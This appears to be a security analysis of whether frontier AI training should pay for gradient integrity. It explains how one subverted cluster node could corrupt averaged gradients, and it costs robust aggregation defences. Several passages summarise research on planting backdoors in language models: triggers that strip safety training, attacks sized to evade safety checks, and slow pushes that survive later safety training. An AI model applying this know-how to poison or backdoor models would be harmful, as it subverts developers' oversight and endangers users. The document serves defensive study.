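# Whether to Pay for Gradient Integrity in Frontier AI Training

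## How a training cluster combines gradients, and what one subverted node can reach

A training run has gradient integrity when every gradient that changes the model is the correct result of running the intended code on the intended data and the current weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and at the end of training they are the model. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how each parameter should change to reduce the training error.

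Developers train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, on clusters of thousands of servers. Each server, or node, usually holds several accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. The nodes combine their gradients at every step, so a wrong result from one of them can reach the whole model. This happens by accident through silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that a single corrupted gradient from one node can contaminate the update that every worker applies. A subverted node is one whose software, firmware or hardware an attacker controls while it still takes part in training. The attacker could use it to corrupt gradients on purpose. Defences exist, but they slow training, and the same budget could buy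 other kinds of security.

### One training step

The figures below are for a hypothetical training run, the "example run", used to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Quantity | Example run |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion |
| Size of the weights, at two bytes each | 2 terabytes (TB) |
| Accelerators | 65,536 |
| Nodes, with eight accelerators each | 8,192 |
| Replicas | 64, each with 128 nodes (1,024 accelerators) |
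| Length | 200,000 steps in 100 days, or one step every 43 seconds |

A replica is a group of nodes that together hold one full copy of the model. It needs many nodes because its memory must hold more than the weights. Adam, the most common optimizer (the routine that turns gradients into weight changes), also keeps a running record of past gradients. Wan and colleagues put Adam's memory use at six times that of the weights, which adds 12 TB in the example run.

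One step runs in this order:

1. The data loader gives each replica a different 1/64 of the next batch of training data.
2. Each replica runs its share through its copy of the model, measures the error and computes one gradient, a list of a trillion numbers.
3. The replicas average their 64 gradients.
4. Every replica applies the same averaged update. The 64 copies started out identical, so they stay identical.

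The averaging uses an operation called all-reduce. In the simplest version, each node forms a ring with the 63 nodes that hold the same slice of the model in the other replicas. Each node cuts its gradient for that slice into 64 pieces. It passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the sum along. After 63 passes, each node holds one fully summed piece, and another 63 passes carry these pieces to every node in the ring. If gradients also take two bytes per number, each node in the example run sends about 31 gigabytes (GB) at every step.

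The machines in the ring pass only running sums to one another, so no machine ever holds all 64 separate gradients. This saves a great deal of traffic, but it also means that nobody inspects an individual gradient before it is summed with the others, unless the developer adds that step.

### Why a plain average gives no protection

In distributed computing, a Byzantine failure is one in which a machine behaves in a completely arbitrary way, malice included. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, brought the idea to gradient descent, and a machine that may send anything at all in place of its gradient is a Byzantine worker. Their model has a central server that collects one vector from each of n workers, combines them with some function F and updates the weights:

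x(t+1) = x(t) − γ(t) · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here x(t) is the list of weights at step t, γ(t) is the step size and Vᵢ is what worker i sent. With plain averaging, F adds the vectors and divides by n. Their first lemma covers averaging and every other weighted sum in which each worker has some weight: a single Byzantine worker can make F come out as any vector U it likes. The proof takes one line. For an average, the worker sends

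Vₙ = n·U − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁)

and everyone else's contribution cancels.

Suppose that for one parameter in the example run, 63 honest replicas each send a gradient of 0.01, for a sum of 0.63. An attacker who controls the remaining replica and wants the average to be −0.05 needs all 64 values to sum to −3.2, and so sends −3.83. The averaging step accepts this value because it sets no limit on its inputs.

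Blanchard and colleagues' lemma assumes that the Byzantine workers can see every other vector before choosing their own. A node in a ring sees only partial sums, so exact control is harder, but it can overwrite those sums, which carry other replicas' work. Crude sabotage doesn't require seeing the other vectors, because a large enough vector outweighs the other 63. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) likewise notes that one Byzantine failure can completely skew the average. *Bant*, by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, extends the warning to Adam and other standard methods that average what they receive.

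All of this describes the worst case. A wildly oversized gradient is easy to notice, and developers commonly clip the averaged gradient, meaning that they shrink it when its overall length exceeds a cap. Clipping limits the size of each step but doesn't change its direction, which a careful attacker would want to control. Working out how much an attacker could gain without being noticed is harder than proving the lemma, and so is working out the drawbacks of replacing the average with a median or another rule that limits outliers.

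The "worker" in this literature corresponds to a replica, while the attacker holds one node, which is 1/128 of a replica. In the example run, that node directly writes the gradient for its own slice of about 7.8 billion parameters. But the nodes of a replica exchange intermediate results throughout the computation, so wrong results from the subverted node also corrupt the gradients that other nodes compute. One subverted node should therefore count as one bad replica out of 64.

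Finding the bad node afterwards is slow even when no adversary is involved. Wan and colleagues note that averaging obscures where a corrupted value came from. In one case, a chip produced errors inconsistently and only for certain data types, and their engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to identify the faulty machines. Unlike a faulty chip, an attacker might detect the test and have the node compute correctly until it is over.

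### What else the node can touch

Information security aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these aims to AI. Confidentiality means keeping weights, training data, user inputs and model outputs secret. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the data or the infrastructure. Availability means that the systems run when people need them. Banerjee and Aarne judge that market incentives protect availability well, that confidentiality is getting more attention, and that integrity gets too little. Gradient integrity is one part of integrity, and a subverted node threatens much more than gradient integrity.

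How much of the model's weights a subverted node can reach depends on sharding, the way the developer divides the model among machines. If each node keeps a fixed slice, as in the ring above, a node in the example run holds 1/128 of the weights, or about 15.6 GB, and the rest never passes through it. Wan and colleagues describe a family of schemes called ZeRO, which divides the optimizer's records among the machines at its first level, the gradients as well at its second, and the parameters too at its third. Spread over all 8,192 nodes, third-level ZeRO would leave each node storing only about 244 MB of weights. But each node has to fetch every layer's full weights shortly before using them, so in its pure form the scheme sends the whole 2 TB through every node at every step. The sharding scheme therefore determines how much a thief on one node can collect, even if engineers choose it for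 speed without involving the security team.

The node can also read the training batches its replica receives, which is a loss of confidentiality, and it may be able to swap them. A swapped batch yields a correctly computed gradient for the wrong data, so gradient integrity still fails, but the damage is limited to one replica's 1/64 share. If the node's credentials allow the attacker to change the stored dataset, the change would reach all 64 replicas.

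Those credentials deserve at least as much attention as the gradients. A node may hold keys or tokens for reading data, writing logs, talking to the job scheduler and loading checkpoints, the saved copies of the training state that let a run resume after a failure. Wan and colleagues describe checkpoints of several terabytes in a remote file system. A full one for the example run would take about 14 TB, counting the optimizer's records. Wan and colleagues also cite a report from Meta of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, the example run would have one roughly every 40 minutes, so restarts and heavy reading from the checkpoint store are routine. A subverted node gains little from a token that opens only its own slice, but a shared token that opens every file lets the attacker read the entire model, however carefully the developer has sharded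 it. Write access is worse, because the attacker could then replace a checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne would counter this by having developers sign checkpoints and verify where each came from.

The easiest attack is to stop the run. All-reduce waits for every participant, so one node that stops responding stalls the other 8,191. Job hangs made up 9.9 percent of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted over three months, and a hung job may sit idle for 30 or 60 minutes before the communication software times out. At $3 per accelerator-hour, half an hour would cost the example run about $98,000. The stall would be obvious, and no check on gradients would prevent it.

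### What a slowdown costs

The example run uses 65,536 accelerators for 2,400 hours, or about 157 million accelerator-hours. At $3 an hour, the run costs roughly $470 million. A defence that reduces training speed by 1 percent adds about one day, or $4.7 million. The added cost grows slightly faster than the slowdown. At 80 percent of full speed, the run takes 125 days, and the extra 25 days cost about $118 million.

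These totals are in line with the best public estimate for a real model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost $490 million. It gets the same dollar figure from rental prices as from hardware depreciation plus electricity. The estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI stresses are often vague. The example run reaches a similar total with about two thirds of the hours at a higher hourly price. At Epoch AI's range of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the example run would cost $300 million to $346 million.

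Three dollars an hour is nonetheless a fair price for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, which would put the run at $431 million or $555 million. Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work in that time. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a median on-demand price of $5.45 in November 2026 for the most recent group of chips. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* suggests that rental prices are falling. A reader with a real budget can substitute the real price, which won't change the figure of one day per percent.

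The example run is modest in size. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but it also finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so larger undisclosed runs are likely. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about twenty times the cost of the example run. The cluster would fit on a single site, since Epoch AI records one with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s as early as September 2024. The example's parameter count may be too low. One LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, uses a figure of 10 trillion for a leading 2026 model. That figure is guesswork, but if it is right, the weights would take up 20 TB, which matters more for weight theft than for cost.

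The $4.7 million is small compared with the developer's whole research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. At those shares, slowing only the final run by 1 percent would add between 0.1 and 0.2 percent to that spending. Engineers do work hard to avoid losses of a few percent, however. ByteDance reports as an achievement that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 percent of its time on productive training, and the missing 3 percent would be worth about $14 million in the example run. The $4.7 million could also pay for a lot of other security work, such as narrowing what each node's token can access or limiting how much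 data can leave the cluster.

That alternative use of the money is the main difficulty, because an attacker who can falsify gradients already controls a machine inside the cluster. The weights may pass through that machine's memory, and the attacker may need only one more credential to reach the training data. If the attacker could more easily steal the model or poison its data from there, protecting the gradients may not be worth the slowdown.

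## What an attacker gains by corrupting gradients

An attacker who controls one replica's gradient could visibly wreck the run, make the finished model slightly worse without anyone noticing, or plant a behaviour the attacker chose. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which reduces what a model can do, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. Visible and hidden sabotage also need to be distinguished, because a developer can roll a visibly broken run back to an earlier checkpoint but can't undo damage that nobody has found.

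### How far one replica can move the average

In the example run, each replica's gradient has a weight of 1/64 (1.6 percent) in the average, so a false gradient of ordinary length changes the update very little. However, an attacker can send an enormous one. Clipping does little to prevent the damage, because it happens after the averaging and doesn't change the direction of the averaged gradient.

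The table below assumes that all 63 honest gradients have length 1 and point the same way, and that the false gradient is at right angles to them. With no attack, the average would have length 1.

| Length of the false gradient | Length of the average, before clipping | Angle between the update and the honest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1° |
| 63 | 1.39 | 45° |
| 630 | 9.9 | 84° |
| 6,300 | 98 | 89° |

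In the last row, the attacker sets the direction of the update almost completely, whether or not the gradient is clipped. But developers commonly log the length of the averaged gradient, and a jump from 1 to 98 is hard to miss. The row for 63 is more worrying because the false gradient contributes as much to the average as all the honest ones together, yet the average is only 39 percent longer, which could pass for ordinary variation on a single step. Anyone who saw that replica's own gradient would notice at once, but the ring passes along only running sums. In practice, honest gradients also come from different text and partly cancel one another, so the attacker would need a shorter false gradient than the table shows. An attack sustained for weeks would be harder to hide, because the log would show a lasting change.

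Some newer optimizers, such as the Muon optimizer used in several recent language models, fix the size of every update, which has much the same effect as clipping. But in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) found that Muon still did substantially better under attack when they replaced the plain average with a robust rule, which limits what a minority of false gradients can do. Their experiments were small, and the language model they tested had only 38 million parameters.

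### Wrecking the run

Small experiments leave little doubt that false values can ruin training. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied pipeline training, in which each machine holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the next machine. They found that a malicious machine could keep a language model from converging by flipping the signs of those results or adding noise to them.

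Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, did this at a larger scale. They pretrained a model of 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps on 128 workers, in eight replicas of 16. A quarter of the workers were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at any one time. Without an attack, the final validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on, was 3.82. It was 9.6 when the attackers sent random numbers in place of gradients, and 10.8 when they added heavy noise. Guessing at random among the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3's vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.8. The attackers corrupted values passed between workers inside a replica and did not interfere with the averaging across replicas. But a replica that has worked from false values still contributes a false gradient to the average.

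The attacker gains little. Each hour of lost training costs the developer about $197,000 in the example run, and the developer can restart from the last good checkpoint. An attacker who only wants delay can more simply make the node stop responding. But a corrupted average, unlike a stalled machine, doesn't point to the culprit, and it can be mistaken for a hardware fault. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that intermittent hardware faults can cause brief spikes in loss and gradient length, and can spread invalid numbers through the computation. Engineers who see those signs will probably look for a faulty chip first.

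### Making the model quietly worse

If the false gradients are no longer than ordinary ones, the damage is limited and easy to estimate. If the subverted replica sends only zeros for all 100 days, the run loses 1/64 of its work, worth about $7 million. If it sends its true gradient reversed, it also cancels the work of one honest replica, and the loss doubles to about $15 million. Both figures are probably too high, since the last few percent of a large batch add less than their share to learning. They still exceed the $4.7 million cost of a 1 percent slowdown, but only if the attack goes unnoticed for the whole run.

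Dolatabadi and colleagues' results show how such an attack can go unnoticed. Their detector, which compares each worker's output with a running average of past outputs, flagged the crude attacks within a few steps. It never flagged workers that reversed their gradients or flipped a random 1 to 30 percent of the signs. The loss in those runs ended between 3.89 and 3.99, which means the attacked models were roughly as uncertain about the next token as if they were choosing among 49 to 54 equally likely ones, compared with 46 for the clean model. Causing this real loss of quality took many more attackers than one replica in 64.

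Malinovsky and colleagues note that more careful attackers can imitate honest gradients, or add small errors that push in the same direction step after step, and that such methods have defeated many widely used defences. Much of that research concerns participants who each hold different data, where honest gradients differ a great deal and a false one is easier to hide. Honest gradients are more alike when a developer shuffles one dataset across all the replicas, so there is less variation to hide a false one in.

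Training loss doesn't reliably reveal corrupted gradients. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes a faulty machine that consistently produced wrong gradients while its loss curve stayed identical to a healthy machine's, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. On another machine, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task, and the resulting model scored zero on the test. The identical curves could also mean that training tolerates small random errors without much harm, but a deliberate attacker wouldn't choose errors at random.

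Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to detect with capability benchmarks. That seems right for large losses in capability. To detect a loss of 1 or 2 percent, the developer would need to know how good the model should have been, and developers don't train a second frontier model to find out. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that states currently have much reason to sabotage models, but they expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons development.

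### Planting a chosen behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular word in the prompt. Most attackers would gain much more from a backdoor than from making the model slightly worse, and corrupting gradients is a better way to plant one than the 1.6 percent figure suggests.

The reason is that small pushes add up. Take one parameter whose honest gradients fluctuate randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of s per replica. Averaging the honest replicas leaves random movement of about s/8 per step. If the subverted replica always sends +s, it adds a steady s/64. After T steps, the random movement is about √T · s/8 and the steady push is T · s/64. The two are equal after 64 steps, or 46 minutes. After 6,400 steps, a little over three days, the push is ten times larger. This simplified calculation ignores that honest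 gradients correct changes that make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. They may do little to correct a backdoor, because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger.

*Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct demonstration that one participant can be enough to corrupt a shared model. It studied training spread over distant sites, where participants keep their own data and exchange model updates. A single participant planted triggers that made safety-aligned models drop their safety training. The server that collected the updates rejected any that made the model worse at ordinary tasks. It also sent harmful requests to each uploaded model and examined the answers. To evade these checks, the attacker limited how far the malicious training moved the model and trained it to answer safely when the trigger was absent. The attack succeeded about 80 percent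 of the time, and the checks detected it 7 percent of the time.

In announcing the paper, Tang and colleagues reported success rates of 74 to 93 percent and detection below 5 percent. They described the attack as malicious fine-tuning and named LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models. In a 2025 workshop version, they reported success above 70 percent on LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 with "a few attackers". The abstracts don't give the sizes of the models or the number of honest participants, and we can't use the 80 percent to make an estimate for one replica in 64 without knowing how many participants were honest.

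The setting also differs from a cluster in one way that makes an attack easier and another that makes it harder. Participants in this kind of training work alone for many steps between exchanges, so one update can carry many steps of malicious training. Replicas in the example run average after every step, so each false gradient can move the model only slightly. However, Tang and colleagues' server could test each participant's model separately, whereas a cluster that uses a ring has no such model to test.

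### Dilution and persistence

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, measured dilution directly. Ten participants fine-tuned models of 7 billion parameters, and some unknowingly held data in which 10 percent of the examples were poisoned to teach the backdoor. The trigger worked less than 1 percent of the time with one affected participant and more than 60 percent of the time with four. One participant in ten has over six times the weight of one replica in 64, so this result seems reassuring for the example run.

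When Zhao and colleagues spread the poisoned examples evenly over all ten participants, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time with only 2 percent of the data poisoned. Their participants trained separately before averaging. When replicas instead average after every step, the averaged gradient is the same whichever replica handles a given example. A replica that computes correct gradients on data the attacker chose can therefore have any effect that poisoning 1.6 percent of the training data could have.

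A 1.6 percent share is large compared with what backdoors have needed in pretraining experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes planting two backdoors in a 1-billion-parameter model by altering its pretraining data. Making the model reveal its prompt took 0.1 percent of the data, and making it produce gibberish took 0.01 percent. The experiment replicates earlier work in which the gibberish backdoor survived later training even at 0.001 percent. The subverted replica could reach that level by altering less than a thousandth of its own share. This is the strongest reason to doubt that dilution protects a large run, although the evidence comes from small models and simple behaviours.

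The attacker does have to sustain the attack. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, placed one attacker among 16 nodes that fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and shared the results with their neighbours. In the run they tracked round by round, the backdoor had no visible effect for twelve rounds. Then it spread quickly, and by the end it worked up to 78 percent of the time on the worst-affected honest node. Because each node averaged only with its neighbours, the attacker had more than 1/16 of the weight in its neighbours' averages.

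*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later training removes a backdoor. The attacker controlled one of four pipeline stages while a 1-billion-parameter model was trained to answer finance questions. The attacker prepared the malicious change in advance and added it to that stage in small steps. The finished model then answered 94 percent of unsafe requests that contained the trigger, and it still answered more than 60 percent after further safety training. When the attacker added the whole change at the start, safety training erased it. Later training can therefore remove a single early intrusion but may only weaken a sustained one. The experiment did not test whether averaging the attacker's stage with honest copies would dilute the change.

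Keeping a subverted node in the cluster long enough may not be the attacker's main difficulty. At the hardware failure rate that Wan and colleagues cite from Meta, an average node would fail about once every 230 days, so a subverted node would have roughly a two-in-three chance of lasting the full 100 days if nobody removed it for another reason.

These experiments differ greatly from a frontier run. The largest model that Dolatabadi and colleagues pretrained had about 4 billion parameters and was trained by 176 workers, while the example run has a trillion parameters and 8,192 nodes. Their attackers also made up a far larger share of the workers. The backdoor experiments with a malicious participant all used fine-tuning, which is short and starts from a finished model. None of the experiments pretrained a model with one false gradient among dozens of honest ones. The experiments also planted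 simple behaviours (refusals, gibberish and unsafe answers). Banerjee and Aarne place secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger, at the sophisticated end of subversion. These results don't show that false gradients could produce a secret loyalty.

### Why an attacker might still choose gradients

Corrupting gradients requires no large outbound transfer. Someone stealing the weights has to move up to 2 TB out of the cluster, past any limits and monitoring the developer has. False gradients stay inside the cluster, among the 31 GB that each node already sends at every step. An attacker who wants to adjust the attack during training needs some way to reach the node, but has to transfer very little data.

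The attack also leaves no poisoned file for an auditor to find in the stored dataset, because any harmful examples existed only in the memory of one replica. The gradients are gone within seconds, and keeping them for every replica would take 128 TB per step and about 26 million TB over the whole run. To find the false gradients afterwards, the developer would have to recompute parts of the run from saved checkpoints and compare the results.

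False gradients also act on the model directly, so the attacker isn't limited to changes that some piece of text could cause. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that, even under robust aggregation, workers that can send any vector can harm a model's performance on new data more than workers that can only poison their data. The paper's worked example is tiny, with 15 workers, five steps and a linear loss function, and it describes the worst case.

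Using that freedom takes skill and access. Computing a gradient that instils a chosen behaviour requires the current weights of the whole model, and a single node may hold only 1/128 of them. The attacker in Ersoy et al. avoided this problem by preparing the change on a public copy of the base model and knowing exactly which layers the stage contained. A frontier model in training has no public copy, and its weights change every 43 seconds. An attacker who could collect all the weights to compute a false gradient elsewhere would already have stolen the model. It would be easier to feed chosen text to the subverted replica and let the developer's code compute the gradient. That works only from a node that handles incoming text, and it can't teach the model anything that poisoned training data couldn't.

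## What robust training costs

The ring in the example run adds gradients together before anyone can inspect them, so most defences begin by changing how the nodes exchange gradients. The change can require more network time, memory and computation. It can also reduce learning, because a rule that ignores some of the gradients gets less improvement out of the same text. In the example run, the extra network time, memory and computation probably come to a few percent at most, but a badly chosen rule could waste more than $100 million of learning.

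### Four robust rules

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) lists four standard rules for robust aggregation: the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the 64 values that the replicas send for each parameter and averages the middle two. The trimmed mean also sorts the values, but it drops a fixed number at each end and averages the rest.

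Krum and the geometric median compare whole gradients. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed alongside their lemma on averaging, measures the squared distance between every two gradients. It scores each gradient by adding up these squared distances to its nearest neighbours (61 of them, if the developer plans for one false gradient among 64). It uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the other 63. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all 64 gradients. No formula gives it directly, so programs refine a rough guess by repeatedly computing a weighted average in which gradients farther from the current guess count for less.

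### Exchanging slices instead of sums

All four rules need the individual gradients, but the first half of all-reduce, called reduce-scatter, leaves each node with only the sum for one piece of its slice. Each node sends 15.4 GB during this half. Each node could instead send its pieces directly to the nodes responsible for them, which would still mean sending 63 pieces of 244 MB, or 15.4 GB. Each node would then hold all 64 versions of its own piece, combine them by the chosen rule and pass the result around the ring as before. The total stays at about 31 GB per node per step.

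A node with eight 400-gigabit network cards can send at most 400 GB a second, so 31 GB takes about 0.08 seconds of a 43-second step. Even at a fifth of that speed, the direct exchange would add less than 1 percent to the step.

The direct exchange gives up the savings from partial sums. Suppose eight of the 64 nodes in a ring share a rack. If they add their gradients inside the rack first, each node needs to send only 1.7 GB out of the rack during the reduce-scatter. Sums aren't enough to compute a median, so a median requires each node to send 13.7 GB out of the rack, eight times as much. Some network switches can add gradients as they pass through, but a median can't use that feature either. These losses matter most in clusters where the links between racks or buildings are much slower than the links inside them.

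The 64 versions of a piece take up 15.6 GB, or about 2 percent of the memory of a node whose eight accelerators have 80 GB each. With a median or a trimmed mean, the node can work through the piece in small blocks and use much less memory. Krum and the geometric median depend on distances between whole gradients, so no node can finish its piece until every node has sent its part of each distance. That wait prevents the cluster from combining one layer's gradients while it is still computing another's, which is a common way to reduce time spent waiting on the network.

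Computation is the smallest cost. Each node has to sort 64 numbers for each of 122 million parameters, which should take its accelerators a few milliseconds.

Most of the theory assumes that the party combining the gradients is honest, as does *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). The example run has no central server, so the subverted node would combine one piece of the gradient and could report any result for those 122 million parameters. The developer could have two nodes combine every piece and compare their results. This would add another 15.4 GB of traffic per node, or about 0.04 seconds per step at full network speed.

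### What the rules throw away

The harm to learning can be far larger. Each replica's gradient is an estimate of the gradient that all the text would give, with noise from the particular text the replica received. Averaging 64 gradients cancels most of the noise, and a rule that does less averaging leaves more of it in.

If the noise is normally distributed, the median of many values has π/2 (1.57) times the variance of their mean. The median of 64 gradients is therefore about as precise as the mean of 41. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end has 0.7 percent more variance than the mean, and dropping three at each end raises this to 2.4 percent. Krum keeps one gradient of 64, so its variance is about 64 times that of the mean. The geometric median is almost as precise as the mean when the noise is spread over many parameters, because the honest gradients then lie at nearly the same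 distance from the centre and receive nearly equal weight.

How much this matters depends on the batch size, the amount of text the cluster processes per step. In a common approximation, the number of steps a run needs is proportional to 1 + N/B, where B is the batch size and N is the batch size at which noise equals signal in the averaged gradient. A rule that multiplies the variance by v changes this to 1 + vN/B. The table shows how many extra steps the example run would need and what they would cost.

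| Rule | Batch much smaller than N | Batch equal to N | Batch ten times N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.7% ($3.2 million) | 0.3% ($1.6 million) | 0.06% ($0.3 million) |
| Trimmed mean, three dropped at each end | 2.4% ($11 million) | 1.2% ($5.7 million) | 0.2% ($1 million) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 57% ($268 million) | 29% ($134 million) | 5% ($24 million) |
| Krum | 64 times the steps | 33 times the steps | 7 times the steps |

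A very large batch therefore makes the median affordable, but it wastes computation even with a plain average, because extra text in each step brings little extra progress once the batch is far above N. Developers have reason to avoid that waste, so the middle column is probably closer to what they would pay.

Real gradients also don't follow a normal distribution exactly, so a median can be wrong as well as noisy. The weights that represent a rare word on input have a gradient of exactly zero in every replica whose text doesn't contain the word. If the word appears in 20 of the 64 replicas, the average includes the gradients from those 20, but the median is zero, so the weights get no training signal from that step. The same could happen to any part of a model that is active on only some of the text.

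In return, the robust rules stop an attacker from setting the direction of the update with one enormous gradient. Under a median, one extreme value moves the middle of the sorted list by only half a place. If the honest values for a parameter have a standard deviation of s, neighbouring values near the middle are about s/25 apart, so the attacker can shift the result by about s/50, however large a value it sends.

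That is no improvement on a plain average against a patient attacker, because a steady push of s/50 builds up about as fast as the s/64 that the same replica could add to the average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that, under any such rule, an attack might bias each step very little and still succeed overall.

One remedy is to apply the robust rule to a running average of each worker's gradients, known as its momentum. Averaging reduces random noise but not an attacker's steady push, which makes the push easier to detect. Malinovsky and colleagues use this method and usually give each new gradient a weight of 0.1. By their formula, the noise in honest workers' gradients then falls to about 23 percent of its original level, so an attacker's push must be about a quarter as large to stay hidden. Each replica needs extra memory to store its own running average. At four bytes per number, that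 takes 31 GB per node in the example run, or about 5 percent of the node's memory.

Too much smoothing can lower accuracy. Malinovsky and colleagues trained an image classifier under an attack that adapted to the defence. Its accuracy was 73.4 percent with no smoothing, rose to 82.7 percent with a weight of 0.3, then fell to 74.0 percent with 0.1 and 51.0 percent with 0.03.

A single developer has an advantage because it can give all its workers data from one shuffled dataset. Bolatov and colleagues prove that their robust method converges only to within an error proportional to how much the honest workers' data differ. With shuffled data, that difference is close to zero, and so is the error.

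### Measured results

A false gradient can look ordinary in every parameter and still be an extreme outlier when all the parameters are considered together. The worst-case error of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median therefore grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of a million in the example run. Older filtering methods avoid this growth by repeatedly finding the direction in which the gradients differ most and dropping those that lie far out along it. But their running time grows at least with the square of the number of parameters, which rules them out for large models.

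Lee and colleagues designed a faster filter called RandEigen. It compresses each gradient with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. With their settings, a gradient of a trillion numbers would shrink to about 2,800. RandEigen looks for outliers among the compressed gradients and then averages the full versions of the rest, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the gradients. The proven limit on its error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it loosens as the assumed share of attackers falls. For one attacker in 64, the limit is about 580 times the honest spread, which is much better than a million but still too loose to be reassuring by itself.

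The experiments are more encouraging. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 134 million parameters, for 20 steps with 20 participants. Combining the gradients took 1.6 seconds per step with RandEigen, 0.01 seconds with plain averaging and about 37 seconds with older filters. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy from 94.5 to 92.5 percent. When a fifth of the participants were malicious, a backdoor worked every time with plain averaging and 7 percent of the time with RandEigen. Another attack, designed to defeat filters, left accuracy at 93 percent with RandEigen and 45 percent with plain averaging.

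If the work grew as the theory predicts and divided perfectly among all 65,536 accelerators, those 1.6 seconds would become roughly 0.9 seconds per step in the example run. That is 2 percent of the step, or about $9 million. The true figure could be lower, because newer chips are much faster than the one in the test, or higher, because the work is unlikely to divide perfectly. The random projection also needs a matrix far too large to store, so the nodes would have to regenerate it at every step or use a more compact substitute.

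RandEigen may set training back more by discarding honest gradients than by the time it takes to run. On each pass, it drops the most extreme gradient and drops each of the others with a probability proportional to its distance from the centre. If 64 honest gradients followed a normal distribution along the chosen direction, one pass would drop about 20 of them, and the run would learn roughly as if almost a third of the cluster were idle.

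Malinovsky and colleagues tested the geometric median by training a 38-million-parameter language model with the Muon optimizer. Training ran for 1,200 rounds with seven honest workers and two that could turn malicious. Perplexity per byte, which would be 1 for perfect prediction, was 1.875 when all nine workers were honest and between 1.876 and 1.938 under three attacks. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, perplexity was 2.268 without an attack and between 2.315 and 2.358 with one. The attacks therefore did little damage to robust training with Muon, even though the malicious workers had over 14 times the weight of one replica in 64.

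All those runs used the geometric median, so they don't show how much accuracy it loses compared with a plain average. An image experiment in the same paper compares the two. Without an attack, accuracy was 88.7 percent with averaging and 88.1 percent with the geometric median, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. When the attacker could test several false gradients against the geometric median before choosing one, accuracy fell to 10.0 percent with averaging and 36.5 percent with the geometric median. But in all twelve comparisons under milder attacks, averaging did at least as well as the geometric median, so robust rules seem worth using only when the attack is strong.

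Nobody appears to have published a measurement of robust aggregation at frontier scale. BERT is about 7,500 times smaller than the model in the example run, and Malinovsky and colleagues' model is about 26,000 times smaller. The traffic and memory figures follow from arithmetic and should hold at any size. The loss of learning is much less certain, and a developer would have to measure it on smaller models first.

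### Duplication, replay and length limits

A developer can also keep the average as it is and check the gradients that go into it. The most thorough way is to have two sets of nodes compute every gradient and compare the results. This halves throughput, so the example run would take 200 days or need a second cluster, and either would add about $470 million. When the two results differ, a third set of nodes has to repeat the work to determine which is wrong.

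Engineers have looked for forms of redundancy that need less extra computation to handle hardware failures. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) describes an earlier system, SpareTrain, which uses idle GPU time and calculations that training already repeats to save memory. *SPARe* (2026) describes a scheme for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs that keeps the computation overhead of redundancy to two to three times. It is meant to keep training going when nodes fail, which is easier than detecting nodes that send false results.

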